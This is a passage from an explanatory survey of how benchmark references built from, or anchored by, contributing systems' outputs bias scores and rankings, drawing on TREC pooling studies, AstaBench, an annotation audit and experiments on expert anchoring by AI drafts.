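The analogy is weaker in other respects. A diagnostic study eventually classifies every patient as ill or well, whichever test first raised the suspicion. In a merged reference, the contributors also supply the candidate points. A point that no contributor makes is judged only if an expert thinks of it, so the contributors can gain even if the experts judge every candidate correctly. Most open-ended questions also lack a definitive check like an autopsy. Finally, a diagnostic study usually measures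 the accuracy of one test, whereas a benchmark ranks many models, several of which may have contributed. The contributors' advantages partly cancel when they are compared with each other, but not when they are compared with an outside model.

Medical guidance recommends leaving the test under study out of the reference standard, just as a held-out reference leaves out the model being scored. Karch and colleagues say this is rarely practical for tests that are already part of routine diagnosis. It is easier for benchmark builders if they record which model supplied each point, but they face a trade-off that also appears in *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the plan for a study comparing two kinds of bowel scan. An expert panel that sees the scans may exaggerate their accuracy, while a panel that doesn't may misdiagnose patients. In the worked example, holding out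 A makes the comparison with C fair but leaves only six of the ten true points in the reference.

A model and a reference can share errors even when the model's output was left out of the reference. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference was an expert's reading or marking of the same images the AI had received. The review found no study in which the AI's output had influenced the expert, so this wasn't incorporation bias in the strict sense. But the expert and the AI will both miss a lesion that doesn't show up in the image, and their agreement will look like accuracy even if the expert never saw the AI's output. Language models trained on much the same text could also share errors, whether or not they contributed to the reference.

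### Whether errors leave the ranking intact

A builder might concede that a merged reference raises its contributors' scores but argue that a benchmark only needs to put models in the right order. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) make this defence in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*. GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, wrote their 57,750 engineering questions and the reference answers. These references came from a single model, but the defence would apply equally well to merged ones. Three LLM judges scored seven models from 1 to 5 against the references, on more than 5,000 of the questions. GPT-5, also from OpenAI, came first with 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30.

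Naser and colleagues argue that "systematic errors in reference answers affect all models equally" and so don't distort the ranking. They also say that the model that wrote the references, the models under test and the judges share no training pipeline. The top three models all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, and the researchers take this as a sign that those references are sound. They reason that if a reference were wrong, strong models would give the right answer and lose marks. Only 1.7% of the questions showed that pattern, and smaller models beat the strong ones on fewer than 0.1%. The researchers treat these rates as upper limits on the share of references that contain made-up claims.

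The defence holds when errors in the reference are unrelated to the models being tested. If a complete reference for the worked example also contained one false claim that none of the three models makes, each would score 55% and they would still be tied. Soboroff describes a good precedent from search, a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees, which found that people disagree about which documents are relevant but their disagreements don't change the order in which TREC ranks systems.

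But it fails when some of the tested models share the reference's errors or omissions and others don't. For example, the false claim made only by A puts A ahead of B and moves C further behind. In ERI, the author of the references, the top-ranked model and one of the three judges were all OpenAI models, so it is reasonable to worry that the effects are unequal.

The checks can't settle this because they look for questions on which strong models disagree with the reference. If the strong models make the same mistake as GPT-5 Mini, they score well, and the question counts as evidence that the reference is sound. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models are especially likely to share mistakes, so 1.7% is not a safe upper limit. The checks also reveal little about omissions, since a response can agree with everything in a reference and still lose credit for a good point the reference lacks.

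The large sample doesn't remove this bias either. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's average is only 0.026 points wide, but it reflects only the uncertainty from sampling questions, and all 5,000 questions carry the same bias. Naser and colleagues also report that the ranking stayed the same with each of their three judges. This is reassuring about the judges, but all three compared responses with the same references.

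GPT-5's first place may still be correct, but a modest family advantage might explain its 0.17-point lead, and nobody has rescored the models against independent references. The lowest-ranked model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 2.96, and bias probably didn't produce a gap of about 1.5 points. The defence is fairly convincing for the broad order of strong and weak models, but much less so for the order of the leaders.

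Research on search systems shows a similar pattern. Researchers often compare two rankings using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 − 2d, where d is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite orders. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a reported tau of 0.89 between rankings based on an LLM's judgments and on people's. Some of the 75 systems were so poor that any method would have put them near the bottom, which inflated the figure. Without the lowest 15, tau was 0.84, meaning that the two rankings ordered about 8% of pairs differently.

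Dietz and colleagues then looked at what happens when systems choose their results with the same LLM evaluator that later scores them. Tau fell to 0.63, with about 18% of pairs in the wrong order, and the disagreement was clearest among the top systems. The errors affected systems unequally because some used the evaluator to choose their results.

Even without that direct link, the top of a ranking can be fragile. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test of search systems, ranked 15 systems using labels from several LLMs and compared the results with its reference ranking. On one common measure, tau was between 0.79 and 0.87, below the 0.9 that Voorhees treats as practically equivalent. Labels from some of the LLMs produced several swaps among the top four systems.

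## How large the advantage is when it is measured

Search-engine researchers have been measuring the contributor advantage since the 1990s. On their best-built tests it averages about 1% of a system's score, and in the worst case on record it was almost half the score. Two recent studies, in settings closer to merged references, both found effects of a few points on a 100-point scale. One used key points pooled from AI research reports, and the other used human annotations.

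### Leaving a search system out of the pool

Each team in TREC submits one or more runs, which rank the same documents for the same queries. People judge a pool made up of the top documents from each ranking, traditionally the first 100. The scoring treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

A system that didn't contribute can therefore return a relevant document and get no credit for it. To estimate the loss, Zobel (1998) rescored contributors as if they had not contributed. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) calls this the "leave out uniques" test. The researcher scores a contributing run against the official judgments, deletes the relevant documents that only this run added to the pool, and scores it again. The average difference over all runs shows how much a future system that didn't contribute might lose. Documents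 that another run also found stay in, so the shortened list is a held-out reference.

Two runs from one team often return the same documents, so when one run is held out, the documents it found can stay in the pool because the other run also returned them. A stricter version of the test removes every document that only that team's runs found. The equivalent for language models would be to hold out a whole model family.

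Buckley and colleagues collected results from several years of TREC. The first two rows are Zobel's results from the milder test, scored with a slightly different measure.

| Test collection | Average change in score | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-3, general search | 2.2% | Not given |
| TREC-5, general search | 0.5% | Not given |
| TREC-8, general search | 0.8% | Not given |
| TREC-9, web pages | 1.1% | Not given |
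| TREC-8, cross-language search | 6.3% | Not given |
| TREC 2001, cross-language search | 8.0% | Not given |
| TREC 2005, AQUAINT news articles | 3.2% | 23% |
| TREC 2004, 25 million web pages | 9.6% | 45.5% |
| TREC 2005, 25 million web pages | 3.9% | 17.7% |

These percentages are relative to a system's own score, so a system that scores 0.300 and loses 2% ends up at 0.294. TREC's organisers treat differences of around 1% as noise, because scores vary by about that much when different people judge the documents or the queries change. The 45.5% is less dramatic than it looks because it comes from the first year of a new task, when scores were low and a small absolute change made a large percentage.

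Zobel concluded that the comparisons between systems were reliable even though the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. An incomplete pool can still be fair if the missing documents affect every system's score about equally.

The 23% loss was for a run by the company Sabir Research. Most search systems gave a lot of weight to the words in a query's title. Sabir instead built its queries from documents that people had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection, so it searched with a wider vocabulary. It contributed 2,750 documents to the pool, including 405 relevant ones that none of the other 49 runs had contributed. Its overall score was only slightly above the median, so it would have lost so much by staying out because it was unusual, not because it was especially good. The next largest loss, 12%, was for the top-scoring run, and no other run lost more than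 8%.

### What a small result can hide

Sabir's run also exposed a weakness in the test. As a collection grows, documents containing the title words fill the pool and crowd out relevant documents that use other words. Buckley and colleagues found strong evidence of this in the AQUAINT collection, and they had reason to look for it only because one contributor searched differently. They suspect, on circumstantial evidence, that the two collections of 25 million web pages have the same bias. No single run revealed it there because nearly all the contributing runs searched for title words.

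A small change in the leave-out test can mean either that the pool is nearly complete or that the contributors all miss the same things. The same ambiguity would affect a merged reference. If five models all tend to omit some kind of point, holding out any one of them changes little, but an outside model that includes such points still loses credit.

A more direct check is to bring in new systems and judge what they find. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, did this with the TREC-8 collection from 1999. They added three neural search models, two keyword-based ones, and 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pools. People then judged 3,842 previously unjudged documents without knowing which system had found them, and only 158 (about 4%) were relevant.

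The researchers ranked all 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the expanded ones. Kendall's tau was 0.993 on the main measure, so the two rankings ordered roughly 0.3% of pairs of runs differently. None of the five new runs moved more than two places.

This is good evidence that a pool can stay fair for more than 20 years to systems that did not contribute to it. But the best of the three neural models ranked only about 50th, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the old pool could measure a system much better than its contributors. Voorhees and colleagues also attribute the result to money well spent on the original pools, which took the top 100 documents from each of 71 varied runs, including several in which people had searched by hand. Assessors judged more than 1,700 documents per query on average.

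Narrower pools are less fair to systems that did not contribute to them. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) describes a test in which systems search documents in a different language from the query. Leaving out one run at a time barely changed the ranking, with a tau close to 0.99. *Overview of the TREC 2023 NeuCLIR Track* (2024) reports more variation when a whole team was left out. A pool drawn only from runs that searched several languages at once was also less fair to outside systems than one that included single-language runs. Adding baseline runs from the organisers made the results more stable.

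New kinds of system may also be at a disadvantage. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) cites some evidence from a 2017 TREC task that neural systems were more likely than traditional ones to find relevant documents that no other system had found. If later neural systems did the same, the fixed judgments would underrate them.

Researchers can count this kind of loss directly. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) defines missing relevant judgments as relevant documents that an outside system returns but are absent from the official judgments. For a merged reference, the equivalent is the number of correct points that appear in an outside model's answer but not in the reference. The mouse tumour virus study did this kind of count by hand for its human-written reference.

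Buckley and colleagues also expect a biased pool to leave comparisons between two contributors unaffected. Comparisons between a contributor and an outsider may be unfair, but only to the outsider, so an outsider's win can be trusted more than its loss.

The reassuring TREC results for contributors probably don't apply to merged references. TREC's organisers take documents from every contributing run to the same depth, whereas an expert may take most of a reference from one model and a single sentence from another. A merged reference also typically has only a few contributors, each with one answer per question. The average of about 1% on the best TREC collections is therefore closer to a best case for merged references than a typical value.

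### Ten research systems and a pooled rubric

The closest measurement for long AI-written answers comes from *AstaBench*. Its literature-review test, ScholarQA-CS2, has 100 computer science questions that people had asked a research assistant. *AstaBench* collected reports from eight research systems and two ordinary language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered without searching the literature.

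A language model then turned the ten reports on each question into a rubric. It extracted the key points and their accompanying details from each report, labelled each point's importance, and then grouped points with similar meanings. No expert merged these rubrics, so the experiment measures the bias of automatic pooling.

The builders worried that the rubrics might favour the systems whose reports were used to write them. They chose five systems with competitive coverage scores and, for each, built a separate set of rubrics using only the other nine systems' reports. They then compared each system's coverage on these rubrics with its coverage on the full set.

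Elicit, SciSpace Deep Review and a version of Asta Scholar QA (which the benchmark's builders developed) each lost a statistically significant amount, averaging 2.5 points (p ≤ 0.01). OpenAI Deep Research and Perplexity Sonar Deep Research each lost less than 1 point, which could easily be due to chance (p > 0.16). The builders don't know why the systems differed. The last two may have mostly made points that other systems also made, so removing their reports would remove few key points from the rubric.

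In separate experiments with rubrics pooled from only four systems, holding a system out lowered its score by 5 points on average. The builders conclude that including more systems reduces the bias. This makes sense because each key point is then more likely to have a second source.

The 5-point loss with four contributors is an average over all the systems tested, while the 2.5-point loss with ten contributors covers only the three systems that clearly lost points. Including the other two would lower the ten-contributor average to between 1.5 and 1.9 points. Going from ten contributors to four may therefore have roughly tripled the loss, rather than doubled it, if the two experiments covered similar systems.

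*AstaBench* reports these changes only for coverage scores. It doesn't report how ranks or the leads between systems changed, or how the other nine systems scored when one was held out. The missing figures matter because, as the worked example showed, a contributor's lead can shrink by much more than its score does.

A system whose coverage drops by only 2.5 points when it is held out could still lose half its lead. In a hypothetical example, the 100 questions have nine equally weighted key points each, 900 in all. One contributor covers 720 of them (80%), including 100 that appear in no other system's reports. A second system covers 540 (60%). Holding out the first system removes those 100 key points, leaving 800. Its coverage falls to 620/800, or 77.5%, while the second system's rises to 540/800, or 67.5%, so the lead shrinks from 20 points to 10.

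Nobody knows whether anything like this happened in the real test. The overall ranking is less vulnerable because the benchmark averages coverage with three other measures, which check whether claims have citations that support them, whether the citations are accurate, and whether each paragraph is relevant. A 2.5-point fall in coverage lowers the overall score by about 0.6 points, and a 5-point fall by 1.25.

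Elicit scored 85.5 overall and SciSpace scored 84.6, a gap small enough for such changes to matter. OpenAI Deep Research scored 79.4 and Perplexity scored 67.3. If SciSpace's coverage lead over OpenAI shrank by 10 points, as in the invented calculation, its 5.2-point overall lead would shrink by only 2.5 points.

The builders also compared the benchmark's ranking of systems with experts' preferences. For each question, experts ranked three answers drawn from six systems. Kendall's tau between the two system rankings was 0.467, which means they disagreed on 4 of the 15 pairs. Without Elicit, whose answers the experts consistently disliked, tau rose to 0.800, or disagreement on 1 of 10 pairs. Elicit was also one of the systems that gained from contributing, but a few points of rubric coverage couldn't explain much of the disagreement. The builders attribute Elicit's high score mainly to its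 citations.

Another limitation of the hold-out results is that each one required a new set of rubrics, and a language model may extract and group points slightly differently each time. The builders could have separated this effect from that of removing a contributor by remaking the rubrics from the same ten systems and measuring how much the scores moved, but they report no such check. The significance tests make random variation between questions an unlikely explanation for the 2.5-point loss, but they don't rule out an overall shift in scores from remaking the rubrics.

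### A gold standard copied from the answers it scored

Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, kept the outputs fixed and replaced the whole reference. They audited a benchmark for software that finds personal information in customer-service messages, such as names, phone numbers and tax numbers. The benchmark has 24,939 prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic.

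Two people, Annotator A and Annotator B, independently labelled almost every prompt. Each label records where a piece of personal information starts and ends, and what type it is. A further annotation pass was supposed to settle disagreements, and the pipeline then produced the benchmark's gold standard. Expert reviewers also labelled about a tenth of the prompts from scratch, so 2,628 prompts had two defensible references, the official one and the reviewers'.

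They treated the annotators' labels as if they were the outputs of two competing systems and scored both against each reference. The measure was F1, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), another name for coverage with equal weights:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A label counted as correct only if its start, end and type all matched exactly.

| Output | Official reference | Reviewers' reference | Change |
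|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |

The 95% confidence intervals are 3.23 to 6.27 points for the drop in A's score, 0.26 to 3.37 for the drop in B's, and 1.97 to 3.87 for the change in A's lead. A looks clearly better than B with the official reference, but the two are practically tied with the reviewers' reference.

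The reason was a default in the software. When the annotators disagreed and the extra pass didn't run, the pipeline kept A's version 98.7% of the time. This happened on 10.6% of all prompts, and no released description of the benchmark mentioned it. The default favoured A in all six languages, though almost nobody would call it a decision about scoring. When the extra pass did run on a disagreement, the official reference matched B slightly more often than A (42.3% to 38.5%).

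On 94.9% of the audited prompts, the official reference was identical to at least one annotator's labels. Much of this is harmless agreement. The reference matched A on 83.4% of prompts and B on 76.1%, so it must have matched both on about 65%. It matched only A on about 19% and only B on about 11%. This fairly modest imbalance was enough to create a lead of almost 3 points. The reviewers' labels matched A and B almost equally often, on 70.55% and 70.51% of prompts.

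The annotators mostly agreed about what counted as personal information but disagreed about where it began and ended, such as whether a title is part of a name. Neither answer is obviously wrong. Any software that happened to draw boundaries as A did would therefore also score higher against the official reference, even though it had contributed nothing to that reference.

Results varied by language. A's score fell most in Hindi, by 7.55 points, turning its 3.97-point lead over B into a 1.30-point deficit. That deficit is too uncertain to show that B was better (95% interval from 4.39 points behind to 1.55 ahead), but the change in the gap between them was statistically significant. In Swedish, A's score fell by only 0.78 points. Kulshreshtha and colleagues point out that the Swedish reviewers' labels also leaned towards A, which would hide the effect. That is plausible, but the Swedish interval,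 from a 7.42-point rise to a 6.58-point fall, is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

Some of the change could come from real differences between the references rather than copying. To try to separate the two, the researchers looked only at prompts where the official reference matched neither annotator. On these, A trailed B by 0.09 points against the official reference, and changing the reference altered the gap by 0.10 points. A change this small would be expected if copying had caused the whole effect, but only 135 prompts qualified and the interval for the change runs from −2.81 to 2.94 points, so the check is inconclusive. These prompts are also unusual, because the pipeline had settled on labels that neither annotator gave.

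### The reference-sensitivity band

Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish a reference-sensitivity band, which measures how far a score can move when only the reference changes. A benchmark builder who has kept the individual annotations can calculate it without collecting new ones. The builder scores the same outputs against two defensible references, estimates a confidence interval for each change in score by repeatedly resampling the prompts, and takes the upper end of the interval for the largest overall change. Here the band is 6.3 points, which comes from the change in A's score.

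The researchers caution that the band isn't a threshold for statistical significance, because they chose the largest change after seeing the results. They also note that A's score gained from the copying, and that the same calculation for B gives a band of only 3.4 points. A benchmark with a neutral rule for settling disagreements might have a much smaller band, so they recommend reusing the procedure rather than the number.

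The researchers then compare the band with the leads between A and B. All seven leads, one for each language and one overall, are below 6.3 points, and three are above 3.4. This comparison is a little harsh, because a stricter reference may lower both scores without changing the lead. For a ranking, the 2.95-point change in the lead is more useful, and they recommend publishing that kind of figure too.

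Humans produced the outputs in this study. A and B followed the same guidelines and worked for the same vendor, so their outputs may have been more alike than those of two AI models would be. The result shows that copying from the outputs being scored can create a lead of about 3 points on a real benchmark. It doesn't show how large the lead would be for language models, and short labels with exact boundaries are very different from a merged paragraph about the retina.

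### What the experiments measure and what they leave out

The numbers from these experiments shouldn't be averaged, because the researchers changed different things.

| | Leave-out test in Buckley and colleagues | *AstaBench* | Kulshreshtha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs scored | Ranked lists of documents | Long research reports by AI systems | Labels by two people |
| Who decides what enters the reference | People judge pooled documents | A language model extracts and groups points | Software selects labels, sometimes after an extra annotation pass |
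| What the researchers change | Delete one contributor's unique finds | Rebuild the rubric without one contributor | Replace the reference with an independent one |
| Change in a lead reported | No | No | Yes |

The TREC test changes only whether the documents that only one contributor found are on the list of candidates. The human judgments stay the same, so the test isolates the effect of supplying candidates. It can't detect a mistake or preference that several contributors share, because the documents they found in common stay on the list.

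Rebuilding a rubric without one system's reports captures more of that system's advantage, because it also counts any changes in how the language model groups points or which ones it marks as critical. It still doesn't detect mistakes the systems share, because the other nine systems' reports keep them in the rubric.

An independent reference can reveal shared mistakes, but it also has its own conventions. The fall in A's score therefore reflects both the loss of an unfair advantage and any difference in how the reviewers drew boundaries. The change in A's lead over B is a cleaner measure, because differences that affect both annotators equally cancel out. It still understates the advantage A might have over an annotator that didn't contribute to the official reference, because B contributed too.

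None of these experiments measures the contributor advantage in long answers that experts merged from several models. The pooled rubrics are closest in content, and the four-system version is closest in number of contributors, so a loss of a few coverage points is a reasonable first guess. Experts could make it smaller by adding points that every model missed. They could also make it larger by relying mostly on one model's answer, as may have happened in DeepER-MedQA, where experts chose one system's answers more often than any other's. The experiments also don't measure how the drafts affect the experts. TREC's assessors judge documents, AstaBench used a language model, and the reviewers in the annotation study labelled the prompts from scratch, so nobody was editing a fluent answer that might have changed their view of what a good answer should contain.

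## What happens to experts' judgment when they start from AI drafts

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people's estimates of numbers are pulled towards a suggested answer, an effect called anchoring. Later experiments found that it affects experts too, though less. An expert who assembles a reference from AI drafts has read several suggested answers before deciding what a good one should contain. The expert's idea of a good answer may therefore have moved towards those drafts. This would give the models that wrote them an advantage beyond having their points in the pool, and the arithmetic of pooling doesn't capture it.

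The experiments on how AI drafts affect people's judgment use simpler tasks than merging long answers. People corrected the output of grammar software, labelled passages while seeing a model's suggestions, or checked values that a model had taken from medical notes. The results show how people behave when they edit or approve a machine's work, but the effect may be larger or smaller for a merged paragraph.

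### What an expert's approval is worth

An expert's approval of a claim in a draft can be weaker evidence that the claim belongs in the reference than finding it in an answer the expert wrote alone. Suppose an expert writing alone would include a claim 50% of the time if it belongs and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Finding the claim in that expert's answer multiplies the odds that it belongs by 50/5, or 10. If an expert reviewing a draft would approve 95% of the claims that belong and 40% of those that don't, approval multiplies the odds by only 95/40, or about 2.4.

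The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is probably right, because a reviewer only has to find a claim acceptable, whereas a writer has to think of it. Drafts are attractive because, in the same example, the reviewer keeps 95% of the good claims, while an expert writing alone thinks of half of them.

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems if they all see the same draft. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which examines how people evaluate AI suggestions, warns that agreement between annotators may overstate quality when the same suggestions have influenced all of them. It also cites earlier research in which people who corrected a program's output made more systematic errors, while people who worked alone made more random ones. Systematic errors are worse for a benchmark because they can favour the model that supplied the draft.

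In an early comparison in 1993 for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences labelled for grammar, annotators agreed on 92.8% of word classes (noun, verb and so on) when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Starting from that output may have prevented slips, or it may have pulled all the annotators towards the program's labels. Either would raise agreement, so the figures can't separate the two effects.

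### Two parsers and three gold standards

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes an unusually clean experiment, though it didn't involve language models. It tested two parsers, Turbo and RBG. A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on (its head) and naming the relation between them, such as subject or object. Turbo and RBG do about equally well on standard tests but often make different choices. They gave the same head and relation for 87% of the words in the experiment's sentences.

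The researchers took 360 sentences from essays by upper-intermediate learners of English. Five MIT students with majors or minors in linguistics annotated them, after two months of training and five months of annotating similar essays. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned the students to different jobs. One annotated the sentence from scratch, a second corrected that annotation, and a third and fourth corrected the output of two programs, Turbo and RBG. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation they were correcting, and they had to mark every word as approved or changed so that they couldn't skim.

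This produced three gold standards for the same sentences. The human version had also been reviewed, so the three differed mainly in who or what had produced the first draft. Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against each one. The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which a parser gets both the head and the relation right.

| Gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score | Turbo's lead |
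|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotation | 82.29 | 82.05 | 0.24 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 | 4.30 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 | −3.45 |

The parsers score almost the same against the human gold standard. Against each of the two standards made from a parser's draft, the parser that supplied the draft clearly scores higher. A benchmark builder who had made only one of those two would have concluded that the parser that supplied its draft was better.

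Parsers scored an average of 6.35 points higher when the gold standard started from their own output instead of a person's, and 2.47 points higher when the gold standard started from the other parser's output. The 2.47 points come from a bias the parsers share, because reviewers accepted choices that both parsers make but human annotators would not have made. The remaining 3.88 points are specific to the parser that wrote the draft.

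Leaving a model's output out of the reference used to score it would remove only the bias specific to that model, not the bias it shares with the other contributors. Turbo contributed nothing to the reference made by correcting RBG's output, yet it still scores 2.13 points higher against that reference than against the one humans annotated from scratch. Both parsers learned from the same collection of annotated sentences, which is one plausible source of their shared habits.

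The higher scores might not reflect bias if correcting a parser's output gives a more accurate result. To check, the researchers had the fifth student rank the versions wherever they differed, again without knowing where each came from. These judges preferred the human gold standard's choice of head over the Turbo version's 64% of the time and over the RBG version's 61%. For relations, the figures were 62% and 58%. The parsers therefore scored higher on references that were somewhat worse. The judges came from the same small group as the annotators and had learned the same conventions, which may have helped the human version a little.

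When a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser made, the judges preferred the human alternative 78% to 81% of the time for heads and relations. When both parsers had made the same choice, the judges preferred the human alternative 58% of the time for heads and 52% for relations. Most of the approved choices that only one parser made were therefore probably mistakes, while many of the shared ones were about as defensible as the human alternative.

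Berzak and colleagues propose a compromise in which people review only the parts where several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. This would save time and should protect quality, but most of the shared bias would stay in the gold standard.

Other researchers found no loss of quality. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had two people annotate Czech newspaper text by correcting a parser's output and two others annotate the same passages from scratch. When the annotators had no other help, the corrected versions scored 95.0 for accuracy and the from-scratch versions 94.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Correcting was also faster and gave more consistent results.

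The two studies may disagree because their drafts differed in quality. The Czech parser's uncorrected output scored about 91 on text of this kind, whereas Turbo and RBG scored about 82 on the learners' essays. A better draft contains fewer mistakes for a reviewer to accept. But Mikulová and colleagues wanted to know whether the annotations were good and quick to make, not whether the parser would score higher against annotations that began as its own output. Their result is reassuring about accuracy but mostly doesn't address the worry about rankings.

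### Suggestions from language models

Newer experiments use a language model instead of a parser, and questions of interpretation instead of grammar. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), Choi, Akter and colleagues asked four experts in international policy to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. The model was an early-2024 version of GPT-4, so the study is best read as evidence about older models.

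The experts first listed the topics in the interviews. Two worked unaided, and the other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, along with passages it had labelled. The unaided pair finished with a joint list of 27 topics and the aided pair with 12. The aided experts mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and seldom thought of new ones.

All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had completely missed five of these, including policing and surveillance as well as civil society advocacy. The unaided pair had considered all five important. With only two experts in each group, differences between the individuals could explain much of the gap. But the pattern is worrying for merged references, which depend on experts to add what every contributing model omits.

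In the second stage, each expert assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one unaided and one with GPT-4's suggested labels visible. Choi and colleagues measured agreement between expert and model with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and reaches 100% when two sets of labels are identical. Kappa averaged 43.9% when the experts worked unaided and 71.5% when they could see the suggestions, and it rose on all four interviews, by between 9 and 48 percentage points. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96.

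If a benchmark builder had used the experts' labels as the gold standard, GPT-4's precision would have been 71% with the aided labels and 44% with the unaided ones, and it would have covered 80% of the experts' labels instead of 58%. Some of this increase may be legitimate, since the suggestions could have reminded the experts of topics they would otherwise have overlooked. The researchers attribute the increase to anchoring, but they had no independent standard for separating good reminders from undue influence.

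A year later, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reported a much larger experiment, with hypotheses registered in advance and 410 online workers who were not experts. Their main task was to label 200 quotes from conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination, using 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

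The researchers scored each model against labels from unaided workers, then against labels from workers who had seen that model's suggestions. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the 20 themes, here on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision and coverage, and is the measure Kulshreshtha and colleagues used.

| Model | F1 against unaided labels | F1 against labels made with its suggestions | Change |
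|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 | +0.35 |

The largest increase on any theme was for health education and support from community organisations, where GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Its score for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons, so neither model had improved.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Workers failed about 12% of the questions that tested basic understanding, and this rate didn't change significantly when they had suggestions. The suggestions also didn't save them any time, although the researchers had expected them to. Workers who had suggestions felt more confident in their answers, which is a problem for any benchmark that treats experts' confidence as a sign of quality.

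By majority vote, unaided workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested. Workers who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on whether the suggestions appeared as plain text, as text attributed to AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions also changed the contents of the gold standard. Unaided workers found 4 quotes in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, and workers who saw the suggestions found 19.

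There is also slight evidence of the shared bias that Berzak and colleagues found. Llama's F1 was 0.44 against the unaided workers' labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's, so the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the workers. A gold standard biased towards GPT-4's labels would probably have raised Llama's score too.

These were subjective tasks. No guideline settles whether a quote about a trusted neighbour is about community organisations, and in a trial run the workers' agreement with one another was only low to medium. The policy experts' task was similarly open-ended. Parsing, by contrast, has detailed written rules, and the effect there was a few points rather than 30.

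Merging a reference involves judgments of both fact and opinion. Whether an eye disease thins the retina is a fact that an expert can look up. Whether that thinning is an essential point, a useful extra or a distraction is much more a matter of opinion. Hwang and colleagues found that pairs of experts who compared the same research reports reached the same verdict, including ties, only 55% of the time, which gives some idea of how much opinions vary. The drafts probably have the most influence on what the reference includes and how it weights each point.

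### Whether expertise protects

Schroeder and colleagues point out that online workers may be easier to sway than specialists. But the trained students who corrected parser output and the policy experts who labelled interviews also moved towards the machine's answer, so some training isn't enough to prevent this. Hwang and colleagues come closer to comparing different levels of expertise, in the same project that ranked pooled rubrics against human-written ones.

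Researchers asked experts to read AI-written research reports and mark any paragraph that didn't address the question. In one condition, four computer scientists chose questions within or near their own fields. In the other, the same four and a mathematician wrote questions on subjects they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The researchers call the participants near-experts in the first condition and deep experts in the second. An LLM judge also marked irrelevant paragraphs in the same reports.

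The researchers then returned 20 reports on which the experts and the model disagreed a lot, with all 151 disagreements highlighted and the model's reasons included where it had given any. For each disagreement, the expert could keep the original judgment, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts switched significantly more often than deep experts (p = 0.004), who more often called the difference subjective.

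This suggests deep knowledge offers some protection, but the evidence is weak. The test treats the 151 disagreements as independent although they come from just five people, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The experts had also recorded their own judgments before they saw the model's, whereas an expert who edits a draft has no earlier judgment to defend.

The deep experts kept their original answer about as rarely as the other group, in only 15% to 17% of cases. Greater expertise made people less willing to say the model was right, but no more likely to insist that it was wrong. If an expert building a reference treats a disputed point as a matter of taste, the easiest choice is to leave the draft's version in place.

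Near-experts also tended to agree with the model more than deep experts did, even before seeing its judgments. The benchmark's overall score matched a near-expert's preference between two reports 65% of the time and a deep expert's 57% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert, though it agreed more with deep experts on the relevance of individual paragraphs. A near-expert's approval of a draft may therefore add less independent information than a deep expert's, even without anchoring.

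The doctors and researchers who reviewed answers for DeepER-MedQA were probably closer to deep experts, because they had contributed the questions themselves. Giving 100 questions to whichever specialists are available would offer less protection against the influence of AI drafts.

### Medical labels that professionals had checked

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a widely used medical benchmark, shows how many errors can remain after an expert check. It tests whether models can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as a measure of kidney function or the risk of a blood clot. The test set has 1,047 questions based on 55 calculators that doctors use. Each question has one correct answer, usually a number, so the labels are not merged references, but they do come from a model's draft that a professional reviewed.

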